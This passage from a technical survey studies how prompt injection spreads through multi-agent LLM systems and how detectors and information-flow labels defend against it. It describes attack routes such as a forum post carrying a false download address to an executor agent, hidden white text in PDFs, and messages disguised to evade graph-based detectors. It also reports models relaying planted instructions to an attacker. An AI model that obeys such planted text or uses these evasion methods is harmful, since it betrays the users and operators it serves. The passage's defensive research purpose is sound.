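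The choice of models also explains some of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages in the chain, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. General capability was therefore a poor predictor of resistance. The file-sharing study used mostly different models, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

The most useful experiment not yet done is to give the file-sharing assistants the same short warning. The warning may work less well there because the file-sharing attack looked like a workplace rule about formatting and filing documents, and agents have good reasons to follow such rules. The persuasive messages were fairly easy to recognise as self-spreading ideas because they contained open appeals to join a movement or continue a tradition.

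### The reproduction number and heavy spreaders

Hop survival describes how far content travels, while the reproduction number, R, describes how widely it spreads. Epidemiologists define R as the average number of others that one infected individual infects. If contacts are similar, R is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection at each one. For example, an agent that talks to three others, with a 50% chance of infecting each, infects 1.5 on average. An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

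In the 30-assistant simulations, assistants infected during the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This average, R, later fell below 1 as fewer clean assistants remained. The number of infections grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, because the attack could spread only when people exchanged files.

Infected assistants varied widely in how many others they infected. Of these assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The top three infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. One file in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections in that run.

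Uneven spreading makes outbreaks harder to predict. Suppose R is 1.5 in two systems. In the first, every infected agent infects one or two others, so the attack always continues while clean agents remain. In the second, nine agents out of ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15. In the second system, 90% of attacks stop at the first agent, and a company could see several attacks fail harmlessly before one spread everywhere.

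Being well connected did not make assistants more susceptible. Among those with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually became infected. Their position affected how soon the attack reached them and how many others they infected.

R is less informative about an attack on one agent. In the company's system, planted text could contaminate S, R and P without reaching E, or it could reach E through a single path without affecting any agent outside that path. A company that cares mainly about E should estimate S(4) and S(5) along the actual paths.

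### Whether more links help or hurt

Extra links create more routes for planted text to travel, but also more chances for agents to detect a problem. Studies of network shape have conflicting results largely because the strength of these two effects varies by task.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied how false claims spread among six agents answering 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. His reproduction number comes from adoption probabilities instead of a count of actual infections:

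R = (1/N) × Σ Pᵢⱼ, over all pairs of agents i and j

Here N is the number of agents and Pᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that agent i adopts a claim from agent j. The chance rises with j's confidence and j's influence in the network, and falls if the two agents disagree.

| Network | R | Average size of a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 1.21 | 5.6 |

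In the fully connected network, each agent receives messages from five others, so an R of 1.13 implies an average adoption chance of about 0.23 per link. If each agent in the ring received messages from both neighbours, the chance per link there would be 0.43. The extra links therefore increased the total spread even though adoption was less likely over each one.

The results in Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, complicate this picture. One of six agents spread misinformation while the other five answered questions over ten further rounds. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model by current standards. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents:

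| Network | Facts, at the start | Facts, at the end | Maths, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| Fully connected | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but the number of links alone doesn't explain the results. On factual questions, the fully connected network did much better than the star, which has far fewer links. It also did best in maths, where agents can check each other's working. The presence of a hub may matter more than the number of links.

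The attacker's position in the network also matters. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), an attacker at the hub of a star network succeeded about twice as often as one at its edge or in a fully connected network. An outsider who plants a web page usually starts at the edge, but the content can still gain the advantage of the hub position if an edge agent passes it to the hub.

A chain has no hub, and content can get lost at each transfer. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports lower success in chains for attacks in which one piece of text must reach a compromised agent that holds the other. Uncertainty about the route compounded at every step. In stars, success was often high even before the researchers optimised the attack. Liang and colleagues' planted instructions were also more successful in stars than in chains, though by a smaller margin.

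Chains do badly when an early agent makes a mistake that later agents cannot check. The chain was the most vulnerable layout in Li and colleagues' customer service tests, where each agent held different facts and a single corrupted message could mislead the supervisor. When all the agents debated the same question, the average attack success rate was no higher than 7%, because each agent could work out the answer independently. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* reports a test of harmful code requests in which the chain refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage and 42.5% of requests ended in harm.

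An extra link protects a system only if the receiving agent can use it to check the content against something the attacker doesn't control. If the company added a link from W to P, the planner could compare S's brief with W's original notes and might notice that the recommendation came from a forum. But the same link would shorten the path from the web to E by one hop. In the simple model, planted text on that path would have a 39% chance of reaching E, up from 27%.

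## Detecting content as it is relayed

To catch the false download address before the executor E uses it, the company could have a detector check the forum post when the web reader W opens it, the messages between agents, the entries agents save in shared memory, the overall pattern of traffic, or the command E is about to run.

| Where the detector looks | What it can examine | What it can miss |
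|---|---|---|
| Outside material on entry | The original wording and its source | False facts in ordinary language |
| Messages between agents | Commands that appear only after an agent rewrites the text | The source of text that an agent has reworded |
| Writes to memory | Text that could return in a later task | Entries that reach the store by another route |
| Pattern of traffic | Unusual contacts, or several agents changing their behaviour together | Content that takes the normal route and resembles normal work |
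| Final action | The exact command, file or recipient | A wrong action that looks like a right one |

The evidence available to a detector changes as content is relayed. When W reads the post, the post's source is obvious, but nobody has tried to install anything yet, and forum posts often contain download links. When E receives the task, a detector can examine the exact command, but the task no longer names the stranger who wrote the post unless the system attached an origin label. Content split across messages or routes can also escape checks that judge each message alone, and *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that existing guard models did not reliably stop it.

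To check the final action, a detector needs an account of the user's task to compare it with. A model could reconstruct the task from the agents' own records, but if planted text manipulates that model too, the reconstruction will also be wrong. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) therefore builds a separate graph of what the user authorised, in a context free of injected content, and compares the agent's actions with it. This works best when the request is specific. If an administrator asks the company's agents to install version 5.2 from the maker's site, a download from any other site conflicts with the request, but the same download is harder to rule out if the administrator only asked them to keep the servers up to date.

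### Following a marker from page to action

Most tests of prompt injection record only whether the harm occurred. If E never runs the attacker's command, the result doesn't show whether the summariser S dropped the text or E received it and refused. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, separated these cases by putting a unique random string, called a canary, in each planted instruction and logging everywhere it turned up. The log had four stages:

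1. Exposure: the string appears in the output of a tool that an agent has called.
2. Storage: an agent writes the string to shared memory.
3. Relay: a second agent reads it from memory.
4. Execution: the string appears in an outgoing action, here a report emailed to the attacker.

The study covered 950 runs on five models. Of these, 764 used text: 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with a defence, and 256 clean runs for comparison. The remaining 186 tested other channels, mainly PDF documents. In the relay test, one agent read a planted web page and saved a summary. A second agent then read the summary and sent a report.

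| Model | Relay runs | Runs in which the marker reached memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 |

Every model read the planted text, and whenever the marker reached memory, the second agent sent it to the attacker. The models therefore differed only in what the first agent wrote to memory. Across all text attacks without a defence, the two Claude models never carried out the instruction in 164 runs, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 53% of its runs.

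This suggests putting the most resistant model in S's position, where it can protect all the agents downstream. Wang tested this by mixing models in a relay that began with a PDF. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary, the marker never reached memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it and Claude Haiku read it, Haiku sent the harmful report in two of three runs. Haiku may filter instructions out of material it summarises but follow those it finds in memory. This is only a hypothesis, because each pairing was run just three times, and the 95% confidence interval for how often Haiku sends the report is 21% to 94%.

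The main relay results also come from small samples. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, and none out of 40 with a rate as high as 8%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the models were set to choose their most likely output each time, so repeated runs of one scenario may be nearly identical. All the runs used one kind of task, summarising material and emailing a report, and the planted instructions were undisguised.

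Checking for the marker would also count an attack as removed if the summariser dropped the random string but kept a false claim. The zero for Claude therefore applies to planted instructions. A wrong download address might get through more often, because it looks like the information S is supposed to collect.

A company can plant pages containing a marker and see how far the marker travels through its agents. If the marker reaches S's brief but never P's plan, the company knows which agent is stopping it and what it would risk by replacing that agent's model. Markers can't catch real attacks, because the attacker writes the text.

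### Defences on the wrong channel

Wang also tested three lightweight defences, separately and together. One scanned text for suspicious keywords before an agent saved it to memory. Another used a second model to judge the queries an agent sent out. The third, called spotlighting, put delimiters around tool results to mark them as data. In the relay test and in a test with planted tool results, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded regardless of the defence. Spotlighting also cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate on its intended task from 63% to 50%.

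The paper attributes these failures to defences built for other channels. The second model examined outgoing queries, but the attack arrived in incoming results. The memory filter examined what agents saved, so it couldn't catch an instruction that was already in memory when the session began. In the company's system, a filter on W's browser would likewise miss an email to the mail reader M, so an attacker could get past the filter without knowing it exists.

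This explanation doesn't fit every case. A detector has to cover the right channel, but it can still fail when it does. According to the paper, spotlighting wrapped tool results, which is where the attack arrived. Its failure looks more like the weakness of labels that Ye and colleagues found inside models. In the relay test, the first agent saved the marker through the channel that the memory filter monitored, and the filter missed it. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks in the later PDF tests. Perhaps its keywords matched the wording in the PDF tests but not in the relay test.

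A model's resistance can also depend on where the instructions are planted. DeepSeek followed none of 24 instructions planted in its memory and all eight planted in tool results. A company that tested only DeepSeek's memory would have concluded that the model was safe.

Wang also hid instructions in PDFs as tiny white text, which only the text-extraction software picks up. In three runs of each version, DeepSeek followed the hidden instructions as reliably as the visible ones. A filter on incoming documents should therefore examine the extracted text that the agent receives, since checking an image of the page would not have caught the hidden instructions.

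### Warnings that arrive with the harm

A detector that misses the adversarial text might still notice a change in an agent's behavior. Wang scored how far the wording of each step departed from the task description, from 0 for the same words to 1 for none in common. In one test, GPT-4o-mini read a planted memory entry at step 1, sent the legitimate report at step 2 and sent the attacker's report at step 3. The first two steps scored 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.56 and 0.71 in clean runs. The score rose to 0.87 at step 3, when the agent was already sending the data.

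A classifier that combined 21 measurements of each run seemed to do better, with an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random attacked run above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the classifier had partly learned to recognise which model was running, and some models were compromised far more often than others. When it was tested on a scenario missing from its training data, its AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57.

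Detectors also had little time to act. GPT-4o-mini usually carried out the planted instruction in the step after reading it, and never more than two steps later. DeepSeek usually took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and carried out the instruction up to 12 steps after reading it. A detector that lowered its scrutiny after a few steps without suspicious activity would have missed those runs. The company's chain gives a little more time because the text needs three transfers to get from W to E, but E could still run the command as soon as it reads the plan. A check on E therefore has to hold the command until the check is complete, because an alert sent while the command is running would mainly help with the clean-up.

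Checking whether the user's task succeeded can be misleading. In the memory attacks, the agent sent its supervisor the correct report and then sent the attacker another, so anyone who checked only that the supervisor's report had arrived would have recorded a success. Counting outgoing actions is a better test, since compromised GPT-4o-mini runs sent an average of 1.26 reports, compared with 0.57 for clean runs. Counting would not catch the false download address, though, because E would still make exactly one download.

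### T-Guard: entry checks and trust scores

Liang and colleagues combined several kinds of check in T-Guard, the defence they designed against their own attack. It has four parts:

- A validator compares what appears on an edge agent's screen with the text the agent writes. A mismatch may mean that something on the page misled the agent.
- A trust evaluator feeds the result into the contamination model and keeps a trust score for every agent in the topology.
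- An access manager stops agents with low scores from taking risky actions, such as changing important files or contacting other agents.
- An updater adjusts the rules after each detection.

If the validator flagged W's notes, T-Guard would also lower the trust scores of S and P, because both depend on W. It could then refuse a risky action by P even if P's message looked normal. The scores depend on the accuracy of the contamination model, which overall slightly overestimated how much content reached the agents. T-Guard could therefore score some agents too low and block harmless actions.

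The researchers built a prototype and tested it on Magentic-One with GPT-4o. They ran the entry checks 1,000 times, half of them with an attack. The checks detected about 94% of attacks and raised false alarms in about 3.5% of clean runs. Attacks were easier to detect in text than in images. For harmful instructions, the detection rate was 97.8% on agents that read text and 90.6% on agents that read screens.

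The complete T-Guard system blocked 94.8% of attacks, ranging from 91.8% in the ring to 97.4% in the mesh. This figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. About 48% of attacks succeeded without T-Guard and 5.2% succeeded with it, so it stopped roughly 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is still a large improvement for a modest slowdown. Blocking an attack took about a second on average, and throughput fell by 8%.

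The results come from one framework, one model and one family of attacks. An attacker can also try more than once. If each planted page independently had a 6% chance of passing the entry check, the chance that at least one of ten pages would pass is 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). The later parts of T-Guard would then have to stop it.

### The cost of checking many times

A false-alarm rate of 3.5% per check can produce a higher rate per task, because a task may go through several checks. If every check has the same rate f and they err independently, the chance that a clean task sets off at least one of n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

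For one update, the company might check ten web pages, three emails, the six messages between its agents and E's final command, for a total of 20 checks. If each check has a 3.5% false alarm rate, about half of all clean tasks would raise at least one alarm (1 − 0.965²⁰ = 0.51).

| False-alarm rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 51% | 83% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
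| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

If 20 checks were independent, keeping false alarms below 5% of clean tasks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per check, roughly one-thirteenth of T-Guard's. In practice, their errors would overlap. A detector that always reacts to shell commands, for example, would repeatedly flag the same tasks, so fewer tasks would raise an alarm than if the checks were independent. But a system that maintains servers would still have many false alarms, because its work routinely involves shell commands.

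Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in tests. Half of the runs in the T-Guard test contained an attack, so about 96% of the alarms would have been correct. If only one task in 1,000 contained planted text, a single check per task would produce about 35 false alarms for each real detection. Reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false.

One remedy is to act only when two different detectors both flag the same content. If both had T-Guard's rates and erred independently, they would both flag 88% of attacks and only 0.12% of clean material. But two detectors that react to the same features make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. The company can also reserve its strictest checks for the few actions that could do serious damage, which keeps n small.

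### Detectors that examine the whole graph

A detector that considers what neighbouring agents are doing can flag a message that would look normal on its own. Graph-based detectors treat each agent as a node and each channel as a link. An embedding model first turns the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages. After two updates, an agent's numbers reflect information from agents up to two links upstream. A classifier uses these numbers to estimate whether the agent is compromised.

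In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach for systems of language-model agents. Their detector ran after each round of discussion and cut the outgoing links of any agent it flagged. They tested it on simulated groups that answered benchmark questions, with some agents assigned to spread wrong answers. Other tests used malicious tool instructions and false memories.

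In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, 46% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of discussion without G-Safeguard, and 28% did with it. The rate before any discussion was 29%, so G-Safeguard prevented essentially all of the spread. It also worked on groups of up to 80 agents after training on groups of eight. But it occasionally increased the rate, as it did among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents connected in a star and under tool attack, where the rate was 17% without it and 25% with it.

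Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. In a debate, the group can recover in the next round, but the company's agents pass the work along only once. A detector that runs only after they have all finished would flag W after E had run the command.

Later detectors include G-Safeguard, which needs training examples with labelled attackers, and XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which does not. XG-Guard had an AUC above 0.9 in all its tests, though G-Safeguard did slightly better overall.

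*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the original attackers from infected agents, which start out honest and then repeat what the attackers told them. When the researchers dealt only with the attackers, the infected agents kept spreading the content. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when they dealt with both groups. INFA-Guard also uses the topology to correct its detections. An infected agent must have received the content from a neighbour, so an apparent infection with no suspicious neighbour is probably a false alarm, or else the detector has failed to flag a neighbour.

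*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the whole path that adversarial content takes between agents. It keeps a separate node for each agent in each round. A quick scorer picks out suspicious responses, and a small language model works outwards from them through the messages, memories and tool results. Once PropGuard has found the source, it corrects the content there and has the affected agents redo their work. Yan and colleagues compared it with older defences on GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows the share of compromised agents after three rounds in a chain. GUARDIAN is a graph-based detector that follows changes over time, and AgentSafe uses permission checks instead of a graph.

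| Defence | Misleading answers | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 44.0% | 29.3% |
| AgentSafe | 52.3% | 10.0% | 31.7% |
| G-Safeguard | 26.7% | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 31.3% | 24.3% | 13.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 29.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| PropGuard | 16.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

The tool attacks are the closest of the three to planted content, because the malicious text arrives through a tool. On these attacks, AgentSafe's permission checks beat every graph-based detector except PropGuard, although they did nothing against misleading answers.

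Results from different teams are hard to compare. In randomly connected groups of GPT-4o-mini agents under tool attack, Zhou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.1% with INFA-Guard, while Yan and colleagues measured 17.7%. If anything, the attacks in the first study were stronger, since 67.5% succeeded with no defence, compared with 48.3% in the second.

All of these detectors need to observe some of the conversation first. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks messages before they are delivered. It holds a message while a graph neural network estimates how it would change the recipient and the rest of the system, then compares the estimate with patterns from clean runs. In a trial with six agents, an attack changed the numbers representing any one agent by no more than 3%, but changed those for the system as a whole by 52%. These figures measure changes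 in the representation, not the amount of harm, but they show why a detector that looks at one agent at a time might miss an attack.

SAIGuard raises an alarm when its error in reproducing the estimated state exceeds

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

The median is that of the errors in clean runs, and the MAD (median absolute deviation) is the typical distance of those errors from it. If five clean runs have errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2, the MAD is 1, and the threshold with k = 3 is about 6.4. A lower k catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Shi and colleagues found that k values from 2 to 4 worked well.

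The average success rate across four kinds of attack was 35% with no defence, 17% with G-Safeguard, 17% with XG-Guard and 5% with SAIGuard. Most of SAIGuard's lead came from tool and memory attacks. It let through 8.5% of misleading answers, compared with 9.1% for XG-Guard. SAIGuard examines only text, so it could miss an instruction inside an image.

Most of these tests start with an agent that has been told to mislead the others or holds false memories. The company's system has no such agent. W reports what it read, S summarises it and P makes a reasonable plan, so a detector that looks for a badly behaved agent may find nothing. The benchmark questions also have known answers, which makes disagreement between agents a useful clue. If one forum post is the only source for the download address, no agent has grounds to disagree.

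### Attackers who adapt

Detectors are usually tested on attacks written before the detector existed. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, argue that the good results of graph-based detectors depend on this. In the earlier tests, attackers wrote long, persuasive messages while honest agents exchanged short, factual ones. A detector can separate groups this different without learning precisely what normal messages look like, and it may then accept almost any message similar to them. Malicious messages that the researchers made to resemble normal ones got past detectors of this kind.

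Their attacker controls an agent and can adjust its messages in every round, whereas someone who only writes a web page cannot. But honest agents may help disguise the attacker's content. When S paraphrases a forum post, the result resembles S's other briefs because S wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest also measuring how certain the model was as it chose each word, a signal that doesn't depend on meaning. The system can then give less weight to messages written with low certainty, or not send them. This made the systems more robust, but the signal faded as other agents repeated the malicious content, and faded faster in densely connected networks. It may also be weak against planted facts, because S can copy a false address with as much certainty as a true one.

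For prompt injection more generally, Wang cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against all 12 defences they tested. Lee and Tiwari's marking defence also failed once they reworded the attack. The main contrary result comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who gave their agents a short warning that still worked against adapted messages. But the warning changed how the agents responded, so this result is weak evidence about detectors separate from the agents.

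T-Guard and the 2026 graph-based detectors have much less evidence of this kind behind them. Their published success rates come mostly from attacks that did not try to evade them, so the rates are likely to be lower against an attacker who has studied the detector. Evasion is hard for an attacker who plants a page and never learns what happened to it. If the detector is open source, though, the attacker can run a copy and revise the page until it passes.

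## Tracking where content came from

In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with its source, carries the label along as agents use the data, and checks it before any sensitive action. The check ignores wording, which a detector has to rely on to judge whether a forum post is dangerous. Even if a false download address looks exactly like a real one, its label still shows that it came from a forum.

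### The rule for combining labels

Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A year later, Kenneth Biba applied similar rules to integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted. In the simplest version, data has a trust level of 1 (trusted) or 0 (untrusted), and an output takes the lowest level among its inputs:

trust(output) = min[trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …]

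Each sensitive action has a minimum level, and the software refuses the action if any input's level is below that minimum. Suppose the company requires level 1 for every command that the executor E runs.

| Hop | Reader | Inputs | Level of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Its instructions (1), the forum post (0) | 0 |
| 2 | S | Its instructions (1), W's notes (0) | 0 |
| 3 | P | Its instructions (1), the brief (0) | 0 |
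| 4 | E | Its instructions (1), the plan (0) | 0, so the software refuses the command |

The level can fall at a hop but never rise, so the forum post's label still applies at E, and would after 40 hops if every agent's software preserved it. The label reaches E even if the summariser S leaves the forum post out of its brief. The software can't tell which inputs S used, so it gives the brief level 0 either way.

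Labels can also list people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes integrity labels that list everyone who could have written the data. Combining two inputs merges their lists, so the label on a brief based on the software maker's page and a forum post would list both the maker and the forum's users. The company could then let E use a download address only if the maker alone could have written it.

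The surrounding software should attach the labels, because models don't reliably copy them. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines a per-stage preservation rate for agents that have to report a claim's source, evidence and history themselves. If three agents each had a rate of 95% and erred independently, about 86% of records would survive all three.

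### CaMeL and FIDES

Under the basic rule, E could never act on a plan that used web content. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program of tool calls, but never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but can't call tools. A forum post therefore can't add a step to the program, but it could still supply a false address. To guard against this, CaMeL labels each value by its source and checks the labels before each tool call.

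In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. With the label checks on, none of the 588 completed attack runs succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 37.5% of tasks without an attack. With the checks off, it finished 67% or 71%, depending on the model, and five of 622 attack runs succeeded. With so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

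Separating the two models thus stopped nearly all of these attacks without any label checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the program for the user's task would never contain. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly reports that, in another test, CaMeL and its own system resisted all 105 attacks with the checks off. The checks matter more when an attacker only needs to change a value in a step that the user requested, as with the false download address.

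FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planning model see tool results as they arrive but hides the untrusted parts. It stores each of these parts in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Without reading the contents, the planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. If the planner does open a variable, its later decisions become untrusted. The rules can differ between parts of a tool call. For example, a message may contain untrusted text as long as its recipient comes from a trusted source.

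In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES without label checks, and none against FIDES with them. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the benefit of hiding data was mainly in usefulness. This table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
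|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

On average, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables. Both models are old, so the checks may reduce task completion less with current ones.

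The figure of zero counts only attacks that broke the rules the researchers had set. An email could still make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary, which the planner could then send to a trusted recipient. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

### Labels that cross between agents and organisations

In the company's system, the labels have to pass between five agents and through any files they share. If any step drops the labels, they no longer protect the system from that point on.

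*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sees what an agent reads and writes, but not how the model turns one into the other. Any storage location the agent writes to therefore inherits the combined labels of everything the agent read beforehand, so stored text keeps its labels between sessions. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along messages and retrievals from memory, and removes them only under an explicit release rule. A model's explanation can't remove a label, which matters because planted text might persuade the model that the text is harmless.

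Agents in different organisations also need to agree on what the labels mean. One company might mark a document as trusted because an employee uploaded it, while another reserves that label for text an employee wrote. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers an assistant that hands a task to a letting agency's agent. It argues that a system should refuse to act on an outside trust signal that it can't assess independently. Passing no signal may be safer, because the receiving agent then has to make its own judgement.

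Investigating an attack afterwards is difficult for a similar reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each organisation logs only its own agents' activity, so nobody can trace content from one organisation to another unless the logs can be joined. It proposes a shared identity system and signed logs from each participant.

### A signed sender and a traced origin

The planner P's signature on a plan proves who sent it, but not what P read while writing it. For that, the company needs a record that links the plan to the brief, the brief to W's notes, and the notes to the forum post.

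A signature can prove where content came from when the content arrives unchanged. If the software maker signs its releases, E can check the downloaded file against the signature, and a file from a false address will fail the check however many agents passed the address along. But once S paraphrases a signed announcement, the maker's signature no longer matches the text.

The two methods work best together. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes checking a message's source on arrival, recording the result as a label, and keeping that label attached in the agent's context and memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer could justify less restrictive labels.

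The labels need protection too, since an attacker who can edit them can make forum text look trusted. Tamper-evident storage helps, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that it can reveal only whether a memory entry has changed, not whether its content is harmful. A false claim that W saved as true would pass the check.

Another approach puts the record in the text itself. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) has each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which passage. The pattern survives moderate editing, but heavier rewriting gradually erases it. The pattern would also show only that S wrote a sentence in the brief, not that S got the claim from a forum.

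Even a complete record of where a claim came from doesn't show that the claim is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it.

### Influence that leaves no obvious trace

Giving every output the labels of all its inputs is safe but crude. An investigator who wants to know whether the forum post actually affected E's command needs a more precise method, and three kinds of influence are hard to trace:

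- A paraphrase can carry the post's meaning without any of its words.
- A decision can depend on the post without containing anything from it. If the post reports that the current version is dangerous, P may order a routine rollback that never mentions the post.
- Stored text can return in a later session, after the log of the session that saved it has ended. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, and proposes attaching them to the memory entries instead.

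*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and Qin, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is designed to handle all three. It builds a graph of what agents read, wrote and saved, and stores the labels with each memory entry so that retrieving the entry also retrieves its labels. For each sensitive action, it finds the outside sources that lead to that action and compares their text with it. It looks for exact markers first, then overlapping text, then similar meaning. It also compares each source in small pieces, because a comparison with a whole page can miss a short planted passage.

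If nothing matches, NeuroTaint tests whether the outside source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If not, it reports that the source influenced the action.

The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, using FIDES as the comparison. Outside content influenced the action in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. On F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, NeuroTaint got 0.93 and FIDES 0.52. The results for the three hard cases were:

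| Kind of influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Effect on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Return in a later session or through another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which was designed to block actions rather than explain them. The NeuroTaint team used it as a detector for known paths between tools. According to Costa and colleagues, FIDES treats every decision as untrusted once the planner has read untrusted text, whether or not the text appears in the action. It should therefore block many of the decisions in the second row. The third row shows a real gap, since labels that disappear between sessions can't block anything. The NeuroTaint team also wrote the scenarios around the three kinds of influence that their system looks for.

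NeuroTaint's main weakness was mistaking coincidence for influence. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the action merely covered the same topic as an untrusted source. If the maker's site and a forum post both recommended version 5.2, NeuroTaint might trace E's update to the forum even though P had relied only on the maker's site. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the 203 flagged cases, it cleared all 16 false alarms but also wrongly cleared eight real cases.

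NeuroTaint works from logs after the agents have finished, so it can help the company trace an incident but can't stop E's command.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The most common objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until they block useful work. Suppose 10% of the documents that S reads are untrusted, and each brief draws on 20 documents chosen independently. Only 12% (0.9²⁰) of briefs would be free of untrusted input, so E would refuse most updates even if nobody attacked the company.

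*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) names two ways to reduce this spread. A company can restructure its system to keep the agents' contexts more separate, or relax labels in a controlled way.

Relaxing a trust label means deliberately raising the trust level of selected data, which researchers call endorsement. Endorsement is safest when the data can take only a few values. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about untrusted text, and a rule can then let the planner use the answer. An attacker who controls the text controls at most one bit of information, or log₂ n bits if there are n possible answers. P could ask whether forum users report crashes, and no post could insert a download address into the answer. But a false yes could make P delay a security update, so the harm one bit can do depends on the decision it controls.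 Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

Garby and colleagues tested endorsement in their agent Randori, which writes its program before seeing outside data. The program states which values to endorse. With label checks always on, Randori completed 65 to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model. Without endorsement, the rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models tested that way.

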